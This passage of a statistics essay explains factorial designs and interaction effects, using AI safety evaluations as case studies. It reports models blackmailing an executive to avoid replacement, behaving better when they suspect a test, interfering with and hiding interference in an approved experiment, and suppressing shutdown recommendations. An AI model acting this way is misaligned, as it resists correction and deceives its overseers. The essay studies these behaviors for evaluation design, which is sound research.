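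For each combination of three constraints, Jadhav and colleagues predicted the result by adding each constraint's separate effect to the baseline, then compared the prediction with the actual result. The largest shortfall on GPT-4o-mini was 12.2 points, for JSON with a senior developer persona and moderate urgency. The prediction was 85.4% and the result was 73.2%, almost the same as the 73.8% for the plain prompt. The combination eliminated the gains that JSON and urgency had each produced alone.

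Jadhav and colleagues call this shortfall a three-way interaction. In standard usage, a three-way interaction is the amount by which the interaction of two factors changes with the level of a third. Their figure also includes the interactions between each pair of constraints, so it cannot show whether all three are necessary. It also counts the baseline cell twice, since

shortfall = combination − JSON alone − persona alone − urgency alone + 2 × baseline

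If chance made the baseline 2 points too low, each of these figures would be 4 points too negative. All eight combinations fell short of their predictions on GPT-4o-mini, but the eight comparisons are not independent because they share a baseline and several other cells.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Whether two factors interact can depend on how the researcher measures their effects. Suppose the harm rate is 10% at baseline, 30% with either factor alone and 60% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 60 − 30 − 30 + 10 = +10, so the factors seem to reinforce each other. Researchers who analyze yes-or-no outcomes often use log-odds instead, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate and log is the natural logarithm. The log-odds of the four rates are −2.20, −0.85, −0.85 and 0.41, and the interaction is

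0.41 + 0.85 + 0.85 − 2.20 ≈ −0.1

On this scale, the combined effect of the two factors is slightly smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The table shows the result expected for the combination on each scale if the factors do not interact.

| Scale | Assumption of no interaction | Predicted rate with both | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Each factor adds 20 points | 50% | 60% |
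| Log-odds | Each factor multiplies the odds by 3.86 | 62% | 60% |
| Ratio of rates | Each factor triples the rate | 90% | 60% |

Yates warned that the rule that effects add up is the statistician's working assumption, not a finding from the data. Fisher had also tried a multiplicative model in 1923, in one of his first analyses of a field trial. The choice of scale is therefore another researcher degree of freedom. Researchers can make this choice without noticing, because logistic regression reports interactions in log-odds by default.

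Some interactions remain when the scale changes. With rates of 2% for neither factor, 4% and 5% for each factor alone, and 60% for both, the additive scale predicts 7% for the combination, and the ratio and log-odds scales predict about 10%. The result is far above the prediction on all three scales. If a factor raises harm in one setting and lowers it in another, no scale that keeps the rates in the same order can remove the interaction.

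Rates near 0% or 100% create interactions in percentage points because they have little room to move in one direction. Suppose a warning in the prompt prevents three-quarters of harmful actions in every setting. It lowers a 2% rate by 1.5 points and a 60% rate by 45 points. The difference is a 43.5-point interaction, even though the warning's relative effect is the same in both settings.

When scores have a ceiling, an additive prediction can exceed it. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 59.8% of Jadhav and colleagues' problems with the plain prompt, and each constraint alone added 20–30 points. Adding three such effects to the plain-prompt score gives a predicted success rate of about 120% or more. Jadhav and colleagues therefore left o3-mini out of their interaction analysis.

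Log-odds avoid impossible predictions, but a cell with no harmful outputs has log-odds of minus infinity. Analysts often add a small number to each count to keep the log-odds finite. When several cells have no harmful outputs, the size of that number can largely determine the estimated interaction.

Percentage points are usually the better choice for a safety decision about how much harm to expect. At the rates in the first example, 10,000 tasks with both pressure and a conflicting goal would produce 6,000 harmful actions instead of the predicted 700. Log-odds are more useful for comparing a factor's effect across models with very different baselines. They are a poor guide to the amount of harm, since multiplying the odds by ten can raise a rate from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 50% to 91%. Researchers should name the scale of the main test in the preregistration and report the rate in every cell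 so that readers can calculate the interaction on any other scale.

### Why interactions need more data

An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose N independent outputs are split equally among four cells, and the standard deviation of a single output is σ. The main effect compares two averages of N/2 outputs each:

SE(main effect) = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

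The interaction combines four averages of N/4 outputs each:

SE(interaction) = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

An interaction's standard error is twice as large as a main effect's. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes sixteen times as much.

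Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculated that an experiment with 80% power for a main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half that size. Interaction estimates that reach significance in such an experiment are on average more than three times too large. Researchers who design a study around a main effect and then search the same data for interactions will therefore miss most of the real ones and overestimate the ones they find.

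The factor of sixteen depends on the size of the interaction. The first three rows of the table come from Gelman's 2023 follow-up, and the last row is the example of pressure and a conflicting goal.

| Effect in one setting | Effect in the other | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
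| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 2 | 55 | 28.5 | 53 | 1.2 times |

Gelman treats the first row as a sensible default, since researchers usually speak of a main effect when an effect is fairly stable. A safety researcher looking for behavior that appears only under a combination of conditions expects something closer to the last two rows. With 100 independent outputs per cell, the 53-point interaction has a standard error of about 6 points, so even a small experiment would detect it. If the harm rates are around 20%, detecting a 5-point interaction with 80% power takes about 8,000 independent outputs in total, compared with 2,000 for a 5-point main effect. Repeated outputs from the same few prompts provide less information than the same number of independent outputs.

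Smaller interactions require much larger samples to detect. In an example from *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, halving the interaction raises the necessary sample from 664 people to 2,656, and halving it again raises the sample to 10,624.

Yates divided the difference of differences by two, which gives interactions the same standard error as main effects, and many textbooks and programs follow some version of this convention. Halving an interaction shrinks the number to be detected along with the standard error, so the 53-point interaction becomes 26.5. Some statisticians seem to deny that interactions need more data. *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) quotes a web page that lists lower power for interactions as a misconception, because power is the same for all regression coefficients of the same size when the levels are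 suitably coded. That is true but misleading, because a halved interaction as large as the main effect is a difference of differences twice as large as the main effect, as in the third row of the table.

Coding also changes what the coefficients for individual factors mean. If a regression codes absent as 0 and present as 1 and includes the interaction, the coefficient for pressure is its effect without the conflicting goal (2 points), not its main effect (28.5 points). Researchers often mistake one for the other, so a registered hypothesis should be a formula in terms of the cell rates, such as "both − pressure alone − goal alone + baseline is above zero".

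### Testing many interactions

The number of interactions grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with two levels each have 5 main effects, 10 interactions between two factors and 16 between three or more. If none of the 26 interactions is real and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. With ten factors, the 45 two-way interactions alone give a 90% chance. These figures are close to the true ones in a balanced design, because the estimates are uncorrelated. The same calculation is less accurate for twelve framings that share a control group, because their estimates are correlated.

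The Šidák correction lowers the threshold so that the chance of any false positive among m independent tests stays at 5%. Each test must reach

p < 1 − 0.95^(1/m)

which is about 0.002 for 26 tests. To keep 80% power for a given interaction, the researcher then needs about twice as much data, on top of the extra data that interactions already require.

It is better to register the one or two interactions that matter for the hypothesis, with their direction and scale, and label the rest exploratory. Otherwise, when the main effect fails, the researcher can search the interactions for one that seems to support the hypothesis. One of Gelman's examples is a claim that the menstrual cycle affects women's choice of clothes, which became a claim that the effect depends on the weather. Similarly, a researcher whose pressure message has no overall effect could find that it works in German, or only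 on long tasks.

Researchers also claim interactions without testing them, concluding that two settings differ because a factor has a significant effect in one but not in the other. In the pea trial, nitrogen had a significant effect only without potash, but its effects with and without potash did not differ significantly. Yates recommended relying on the average response unless a series of experiments showed the same pattern.

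### Fractional designs and aliasing

A full factorial design with five two-level factors has 32 cells, and one with ten has 1,024. A fractional design runs only a planned selection of these cells, but this causes aliasing, where two or more effects cannot be told apart.

The smallest example tests three factors in four cells instead of eight. The design codes each level as −1 (absent) or +1 (present) and sets the third factor to the product of the other two, C = AB. Suppose A is pressure, B is the conflicting goal, and C is whether the files have long names, which doesn't affect the agent's behavior. The harm rates are then the same as before.

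| A (pressure) | B (conflicting goal) | C = AB (long file names) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 2% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 4% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 5% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 60% |

To estimate the main effect of C, the researcher compares the two cells that have long names with the two that do not:

(2 + 60)/2 − (4 + 5)/2 = 26.5 points

Long file names appear to raise harm by 26.5 points, although they have no effect. The estimate is the interaction between pressure and the goal, in its halved form. Running each cell a million times would not correct this error. If long file names reduced harm by 26.5 points, the two effects would cancel out and the estimate would be zero.

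Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, give a simple rule for finding aliases. Multiplying a column by itself gives a column of +1s, which they write as I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives I = ABC. Multiplying that by A gives A = BC, and by B gives B = AC. Every main effect in this design is aliased with the interaction between the other two factors.

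They classify designs by resolution, which shows how serious the aliasing is.

| Resolution | Main effects are aliased with | Two-way interactions are aliased with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-way interactions | Main effects and sometimes each other | 3 factors in 4 cells |
| IV | Three-way interactions or higher | Each other | 4 factors in 8 cells |
| V | Four-way interactions or higher | Three-way interactions or higher | 5 factors in 16 cells |

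Running the missing cells removes the ambiguity. In the other half of the file example, C = −AB, so the cells with long names are those with only pressure or only the goal. The same comparison now gives −26.5 points. The two estimates average to zero, the true effect of long names, and half their difference is 26.5, the halved interaction. Box and Hunter recommend fractions for experiments run in stages, because a later stage can resolve ambiguities left by the first. They also recommend fractions for screening many factors and when prior knowledge rules out certain interactions.

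A fractional design saves money only if each additional cell is expensive. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) compares fractions with full designs that have the same total number of units, which here would be outputs. A half-fraction has twice as many outputs in each cell, but each cell also counts for twice as much in the estimate, so on average over the possible fractions, the estimated precision is the same as in the full design. The fraction also adds aliasing. For most prompt experiments, a script can assemble 32 prompts as easily as 16, so the researcher should spread the same number of outputs over the full design.

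Chen also shows that researchers who assume the aliased effects are zero can use that assumption in a full design, with an estimated variance no larger than that of the usual analysis. The full design also lets them test the assumption. But letting that test decide which analysis to report is a forking path and can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often, so researchers should choose the analysis in advance.

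Even a well-planned fractional design can lose cells. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, preregistered 242 configurations but ran only 167 because of rate limits and database problems. It discloses the change and reports that the remaining cells still allowed estimates of 22 main effects and 28 two-way interactions. One of the four levels of a factor never ran. The paper describes this as reduced power for that level, but data on the other three levels cannot show how the missing one interacts with other factors. A registration for a fractional design should therefore list which cells to run first and which effects the researcher will drop if some cells fail.

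### Five ingredients in sixteen combinations

Fractions make more sense when each cell requires training a model. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested whether five published improvements to language models still help when developers combine them. Each was a switch that could be on or off in a small model with about 51 million parameters:

- E replaced most feed-forward layers with a mixture of experts.
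- M used the Muon optimizer for most of the weights.
- H replaced six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a cheaper kind of memory.
- S added extra normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.
- G added a gate to the output of each attention layer and shrank other layers to pay for it.

Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations of the five switches, choosing those with an odd number on (five with one, ten with three and one with all five). This is a resolution V design, so it separates main effects and two-way interactions from each other. Sengupta trained two models per combination, with different random seeds, each on about 300 million tokens. The outcome was the loss on unseen text, where lower is better.

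| Effect | Average change in loss |
|---|---|
| E | −0.098 |
| M | −0.051 |
| H | −0.037 |
| S | −0.019 |
| G | +0.002 |
| Largest two-way interaction (M with H) | +0.012 |

A Šidák correction for 15 comparisons gave a margin of ±0.0043. Four main effects and six of the ten two-way interactions exceeded it. The main effects were nearly the same with both seeds. Sengupta concludes that the large gains are mostly additive, with small interactions.

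Those interactions are reported as half the difference of differences. If higher-order effects are negligible, Muon lowers the loss by 0.051 + 0.012 = 0.063 without the hybrid and by 0.051 − 0.012 = 0.039 with it, a full difference of 0.024. Sengupta describes the largest interaction as below the study's practical bound of 0.02 even after adding the margin, which is true of the halved figure but not of the full difference.

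Adding the gate to a model with every switch off lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as the average gain from extra normalization. But averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate made almost no difference. A developer who tested each factor separately would have kept the gate and expected a gain that mostly disappears when the others are present.

The design could not separate the gate's main effect from the four-way interaction of the other switches, so the gate's near-zero average could come from two larger effects that cancel out. The interaction of Muon and the hybrid is likewise aliased with the three-way interaction of G, S and E. Repeating the runs with a second seed reduced the noise but did not remove these aliases. The model with all five switches had the lowest loss of the 16, but Sengupta did not train the same model without the gate, so the study cannot show whether the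 gate helps when the other four switches are on.

The study's results suggest that some higher-order interactions are real. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the main effects and two-way interactions together predict that adding the gate alone would raise the loss by about 0.001, but it lowered the loss by 0.019. The difference of 0.02 is more than five times the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.0036). The comparison uses only one seed, but running the other 16 combinations would show whether these interactions are real.

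Sengupta's first analysis also shows the risk of assuming that most effects are zero. With one seed, there were 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate, so no data were left over to measure noise. Sengupta instead used a standard method that treats the spread of the estimated effects as noise, which assumes that most factors and interactions do nothing. Many of them did have effects, so the method overestimated the noise about sixfold, and only E, M and H stood out from it. The second seed revealed the effect of S and several interactions.

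### When one factor at a time is enough

A one-factor-at-a-time test is often the right choice for a narrow causal question. Suppose a company wants to know whether deleting one sentence from its chatbot's system prompt would change how often the chatbot refuses requests. The company needs the effect of deleting the sentence from its current prompt, not an average effect across prompts that nobody uses. Dividing the outputs between two cells, with and without the sentence, also measures this effect more precisely than dividing the same number among four. But the result applies only to that prompt, and the company would have to repeat the test after changing anything else that might interact with the sentence.

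If factors do not interact, each factor has the same effect at every setting of the others, so a one-factor-at-a-time design gives the right answer. But in that case a factorial design also measures every effect with fewer outputs, so the main argument for varying one factor at a time is that it is simpler to run and explain. Yates accepted the assumption of independence for some manufacturing processes but not for biological experiments. Factorial results also support broader claims. *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments* (Walker, 1938) argues that a conclusion about a factor has a wider basis if other conditions varied during the study than if they stayed constant.

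A researcher screening 20 possible causes of harmful behavior cannot run all 1,048,576 combinations, but changing one factor at a time takes only 21 cells. Changing one factor at a time works if at least one factor has a large effect alone. In the opening example, though, pressure alone raised the harm rate from 2% to 4%, a difference that 100 outputs per cell could not distinguish from chance. The researcher would probably drop pressure and never find the 60% rate.

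A fractional design could screen the same 20 factors in 24 cells, with each factor present in half of them. Pressure and the conflicting goal would then often appear together, so the estimated effect of pressure would include some of the harm they cause jointly. At resolution III, aliasing could also assign that harm to a factor that did not contribute to it, as it did with the long file names. The researcher therefore needs a second experiment, preferably a full factorial on the few factors that stand out. This approach relies on effect sparsity, the assumption that only a few factors matter. Box and Hunter note that if only two or three matter, a suitable fraction already contains every combination of them.

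Long prompts can make a model perform worse, which constrains the design of prompt experiments. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) proposes screening designs in which every prompt contains the same number of components, such as worked examples or an instruction to check the answer. Each component appears equally often, and each pair appears together equally often, as far as the numbers allow. For example, seven prompts with three components each can cover seven components so that every component appears three times and every pair once. Adding one component always means leaving out another, so such a design measures how useful a component is compared with the alternatives rather than with an empty prompt.

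A researcher who can run only a one-factor-at-a-time design can still add one cell with every suspected factor present. If its rate is far from the sum of the separate effects, the factors interact, though the extra cell cannot show which ones. In the opening example, the separate effects add up to a predicted rate of 7%, but the observed rate in that cell is 60%. A result close to the prediction is less conclusive, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel out.

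## Interactions found in safety evaluations

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether language models would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Each of 16 models played an AI agent that could read and send emails at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair, which the model could threaten to expose. Anthropic varied two factors. One was a threat, in which emails said that the executive would replace the model that day. The other was a goal conflict, in which the system prompt told the model to serve American interests while the company was moving to a global strategy. A judge model, helped by a text search, classified 100 outputs per cell.

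No model blackmailed the executive when both factors were absent. The table gives the other published blackmail rates for nine of the models.

| Model | Threat alone | Threat and goal conflict | Largest possible interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 96% | 10 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 79% | 13 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 95% | 17 points |
| Grok 3 Beta | 51% | 80% | 29 points |
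| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 79% | 54 points |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 6% | 67% | 61 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 65% | 64 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 80% | 80 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Anthropic's main results omit the fourth cell, the blackmail rate under goal conflict alone, so they give only an upper limit on the interaction. For GPT-4.1, the interaction is 80 − 0 − g + 0 percentage points, where g is the missing rate. The threat alone had no effect on this model, so the interaction is positive on every scale unless goal conflict alone produced blackmail at least 80% of the time. A researcher who tested only the threat would have concluded that GPT-4.1 does not blackmail.

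For Claude Opus 4, the threat alone was enough to elicit blackmail, and the sign of the threat's interaction with goal conflict is uncertain. If goal conflict alone produced blackmail 5% of the time, the interaction would be positive in percentage points (96 − 86 − 5 + 0 = +5) but negative in log-odds (about −1.2, after adding half an output to each count).

The published cells allow a test of the goal conflict's effect when the threat was present. GPT-4.1's rise from 0 to 80 blackmail attempts per 100 would remain significant under any reasonable correction for testing 16 models. Opus 4's rise from 86 to 96 has a p-value of about 0.01, which is above the corrected threshold of about 0.003.

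The threat of replacement also differed between the two conditions. The replacement model had the opposite goal when there was a goal conflict, while the emails in the other condition described it as a technical upgrade with the same priorities. Part of any interaction may therefore come from this difference, since replacement by a model with the opposite goal would also defeat the assigned goal.

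Anthropic studied goal conflict alone in a different scenario, where a supposed rival company asked for secret documents. Opus 4 leaked them 57% of the time under goal conflict alone and 96% under both pressures, while the control rate was zero. These rates cannot substitute for the missing data in the blackmail table, because the two behaviors respond differently to the pressures. GPT-4.1 leaked documents in 99% of runs under goal conflict alone, and Sonnet 3.7 in 4%. Opus 4's leak rate also varied with the assigned goal, from 2% to 84% across eight goals.

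### Newer models and recognition of the test

A follow-up in 2026 ran Anthropic's scenarios on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 outputs per condition. In the small models, the threat alone produced blackmail 0–1% of the time, and only the two pressures together produced it regularly, so testing one factor at a time would have made these models look safe. Ministral 8B, for example, blackmailed the executive in 18% of runs under both pressures.

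Nearly all of Ministral's 18% is interaction when measured in percentage points, but there may be no interaction in log-odds. A model with true rates of 0.1% under neither pressure and 1.5% under either one alone would reach about 19% under both if their effects on the log-odds added. With 100 outputs per cell, a researcher cannot tell 1.5% from zero. The two pressures therefore need not work together in any special way to produce the 18%, though it is just as dangerous if they don't.

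DeepSeek Chat, by contrast, blackmailed the executive in 24% of runs under the threat alone and 72% under both pressures. The gap between 24% and the small models' 0–1% is too large to be chance, even after correction for all 22 models, so the need for both pressures varies by model.

The follow-up also varied the instructions, and the conclusion about their effect depends on the scale used. It reports that telling DeepSeek V4 Pro to behave safely worked well against leaking secrets but poorly against blackmail. Leaking fell 42 points, from 54% to 12%, and blackmail fell 35 points, from 99% to 64%. But the instruction divided the odds of leaking by about 9 and the odds of blackmail by more than 50, so in log-odds it worked better against blackmail. The remaining 64% blackmail rate is still the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to deploy the model.

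The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the follow-up almost never blackmailed anyone. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had blackmail rates of 0–1% under every instruction tested, including a statement that no human would review their actions. Opus 4's rate had been 96% in Anthropic's experiment, and GPT-4.1's was 91% in the follow-up. Other developers' models had not improved in the same way. The rate was 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 99% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

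Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained the behavior away, or their newer models may recognize the test. In its responses, Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test, and OpenAI's interface does not show the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Both explanations could be true, and a rate of 0% in every cell is consistent with either.

Anthropic's 2025 experiment gives some evidence that recognizing an evaluation changes a model's behavior. In one variant, the system prompt told Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those runs. It said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those runs.

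This comparison is not randomized, because the model's output determined which group each run fell into. The model may have been more likely to describe the situation as real in runs where it was already heading toward blackmail. The effect of the notice itself is clearer. Even if every run without a stated verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been 30%, far below the 96% without the notice. But the notice may have reduced blackmail by prompting more careful thought, as well as by raising suspicion of a test.

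A model that rarely blackmails may still behave badly in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but new failures in other simulations. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Sonnet 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and GPT-5.5 in 7, though they told the team about it.

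Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. It hid it in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that the scenario might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. Recognizing a possible test therefore did not always go with better behavior, but 20 runs are too few to show whether it had any effect. Lynch and colleagues found these scenarios by searching for failures, so the rates do not show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

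### Twelve factors at once

Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the blackmail prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, which complicates any later comparison between cells. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. The threat may have caused the difference, but the researcher chose the wording because it worked in that exact setting, so almost any change to the setting might have reduced the rate.

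*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem circular analysis and reports a preregistered study designed to limit it. The study, from the AI Security Institute, measured unsanctioned behavior, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. Examples include hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down and marking a security alert as spam. The study used 11 simulated environments and varied 12 factors. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, and six were not.

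| Type | Factor | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | Whether people's aims oppose the AI's |
| Strategic | Threat | Replacement, a milder or indirect threat, or none |
| Strategic | Oversight | Whether a person will review the AI's actions |
| Strategic | Efficacy | Whether the action would achieve its purpose |
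| Strategic | Reasoning privacy | Whether people can see the AI's reasoning |
| Non-strategic | Anti-misalignment instruction | How firmly the prompt forbids unwanted actions |
| Non-strategic | Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task |
| Non-strategic | Filler | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Non-strategic | Date | When the scenario takes place |
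| Non-strategic | Reasoning tag | The label that marks the AI's reasoning |

Some factors had up to eight levels, so a full factorial design would have had more than seven million cells. The researchers instead drew each factor's level at random, independently of the others, for each of 628,653 outputs from 23 models. Another model, GPT-5, judged the outputs.

The researchers' first environments produced almost no unsanctioned behavior, so they too had to revise them. To avoid tuning the environments to one condition, they tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes comparisons between conditions fairer, but not completely fair, because the random draws were weighted toward conditions the researchers expected to cause trouble. Goal conflict, for instance, was present in 75% of draws, so revisions that worked best with a conflict had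 an advantage. The researchers also still adjusted the environments until models misbehaved.

The statistical model is a Bayesian logistic regression:

odds of unsanctioned behavior = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current level. The researchers gave every c a prior centered on zero, so that large estimated effects required evidence.

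Goal instructions, goal conflict, anti-misalignment instructions and independence instructions had the largest effects. According to the institute's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, goal instructions and goal conflict each changed the rate of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either had a significant effect in a single model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. This consistency is hard to attribute to chance, even though the count does not correct for hundreds of tests. Efficacy had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully weighing the consequences of their actions.

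The researchers measured how much each set of factors improved the regression's predictions to compare the two types. If the strategic factors alone improved the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50 and all twelve by 100, the strategic share would be (60 − 50 + 100)/(2 × 100) = 55%. In the 17 models with enough data, the share was slightly over half on average and mostly between 30% and 70%, with no clear trend by capability. The share depends on which factors the researchers chose, so a study with different instructions could have found a different one.

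More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this came from one environment. In it, a user asked the AI to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and the researchers counted failure to send it as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email unless there was a goal conflict, in which case they often asked the user for clarification. When the researchers removed this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. The effect of goal conflict therefore depends on the environment, which an average over environments hides.

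The study does not estimate interactions between its 12 factors. Its formula gives each factor one effect in log-odds, regardless of the levels of the other factors. If a threat had no effect without a goal conflict and a large effect with one, as GPT-4.1's results suggest, the formula would give an intermediate effect that is wrong in both settings.

In an exploratory test described in an appendix, Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether efficacy mattered more when the AI had a goal, when nobody was watching or under certain reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions. They did not look further because interactions are harder to measure, might average out across models and environments, and are probably smaller than main effects. The second reason also supports examining models separately, since an interaction that averages out across models can still be dangerous in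 one of them.

The researchers' own check suggests that their regression is missing something. For a few pairs of model and environment, they collected 30 outputs under identical conditions to measure how predictable the behavior was. On average, the regression captured only about half of what the conditions could in principle explain, even with extra factors specific to each environment. Interactions are one possible source of the rest. Because the researchers drew the factors independently and published their data, others can test particular pairs of factors for interactions.

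Changing one factor at a time from a fixed baseline would often have shown no effect. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the rate to 0.15%, a difference too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. The researchers varied all the factors at once, so they could measure each factor's effect in settings where the behavior was more common.

The institute's summary says the results support the claim that earlier examples partly reflected genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious, and says it offers no direct evidence on such questions because it does not model what the AI believes or wants.

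Models' suspicion that they are being tested also complicates this study. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflict at most doubled the odds that the model would say it suspected a test. If suspicion makes a model behave better, misbehavior could be lowest in the cell that combines several pressures, because that cell looks most like a test. A researcher would then see a negative interaction that does not reflect how the model responds to real pressure.

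In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues used less heavily tuned settings. They varied features of the agent (the model, its system prompt and its tools) and of the environment (the stakes, the oversight and the agent's influence on the outcome) in four realistic scenarios. Scheming was close to zero at baseline but depended strongly on short snippets added to the system prompt. A researcher who varied only the stakes or the oversight from that baseline would have concluded that neither matters. Their effects can be measured only when a snippet makes scheming common enough, so any effect found this way has been shown only for agents with that snippet.

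### Framing and choice in an agent's next action

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way researchers ask an agent to act changes how much it responds to a safety rule. The study used 300 pairs of situations that differ in one fact. In one pair, an agent is about to upload a file, and company policy either permits or forbids the upload. Sensitivity is how much more often the model takes the action when the action is safe than when it is unsafe. A model that always takes the safe action and never takes the unsafe one scores 100 points.

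The experiment crossed two factors, framing and choice set. Under the checkpoint framing, the prompt said the response was only a decision and that no tool would run. Under the natural framing, the model continued its task. The choice set was either binary (take the action or stop) or open (the model could also do something else).

| Model | Checkpoint, binary | Checkpoint, open | Natural, binary | Natural, open | Interaction (95% interval) |
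|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | +12.1 (7.4 to 16.8) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | +28.0 (22.8 to 33.4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | +18.9 (14.3 to 23.6) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | +13.4 (9.1 to 17.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | −24.1 (−27.9 to −20.4) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | +16.1 (10.4 to 21.6) |

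Mistral's results show how badly testing one factor at a time can mislead. Compared with the natural, open condition, the checkpoint framing alone lowered the model's measured sensitivity to safety from 38.2 to 35.1, and the binary choice alone lowered it to 19.9. Together they raised it to 44.8, whereas adding the two separate effects predicts 16.8.

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the checkpoint framing increased sensitivity in all six models. This is true of the main effect, which averages over both choice sets, but the framing slightly lowered sensitivity in Mistral with open choices and in DeepSeek with binary ones.

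All six interactions remain significant after correction for multiple tests, since even the smallest is about five standard errors from zero. In four models, restricting the choice raised sensitivity under one framing and lowered it under the other. Rescaling the sensitivity score would not change this reversal, as long as the rescaling preserved the order of the scores. However, sensitivity is a difference between two rates, and calculating it from the log-odds of those rates could order the cells differently. The log-odds version would also be unstable, because the models took the safe action nearly 100% of the time in most of the main tests.

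The interaction is negative for DeepSeek and positive for the other five models, and a test of whether the six interactions are equal gives a p-value far below any corrected threshold. A correction based on one model would therefore increase the error on another.

The cause is less certain, because both factors changed more than their names suggest. In the natural, binary condition, the prompt described the proposed call as "the only permitted next action" apart from stopping. Some models may have treated the word "permitted" as authorization, which could explain why the safety fact had almost no effect on Gemma and GLM there. The presence of alternatives is a less likely explanation, since the models chose an alternative in only 111 of 43,200 responses.

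### Advice about cancer treatment

The main finding of *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) is an interaction. The researchers asked 14 models five questions about each of 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones, such as colloidal silver. They varied whether the questions were positive ("effective", "safe") or negative ("ineffective", "dangerous"), and whether the models got them in one conversation or separately. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, scored all five answers together.

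| Treatment | Positive questions | Negative questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 15.4% unsafe | 1.6% unsafe | +13.9 points |
| Evidence-based | 8.7% unsafe | 13.4% unsafe | −4.7 points |

Kouzy and colleagues compare the two cells in which the user's view conflicts with the evidence (14.4%) with the other two (5.1%). They call the 9.3-point difference the effect of framing, but it is half the interaction between treatment and tone. Positive tone raised the rate by 13.9 points for alternative treatments and lowered it by 4.7 points for standard ones (p = 0.06), which makes the interaction 18.6 points. A researcher who tested only alternative treatments would have concluded that positive questions are dangerous, while one who tested only standard treatments would have found no significant effect of tone.

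This interaction is more than five standard errors from zero in both percentage points and log-odds if all the conversations are treated as independent. Each model contributed many conversations, so they are not independent, and accounting for this raises the p-value for framing to 0.009. That is slightly above the threshold corrected for all seven effects in a 2×2×2 design (0.007), but framing was the study's main hypothesis and does not need that correction.

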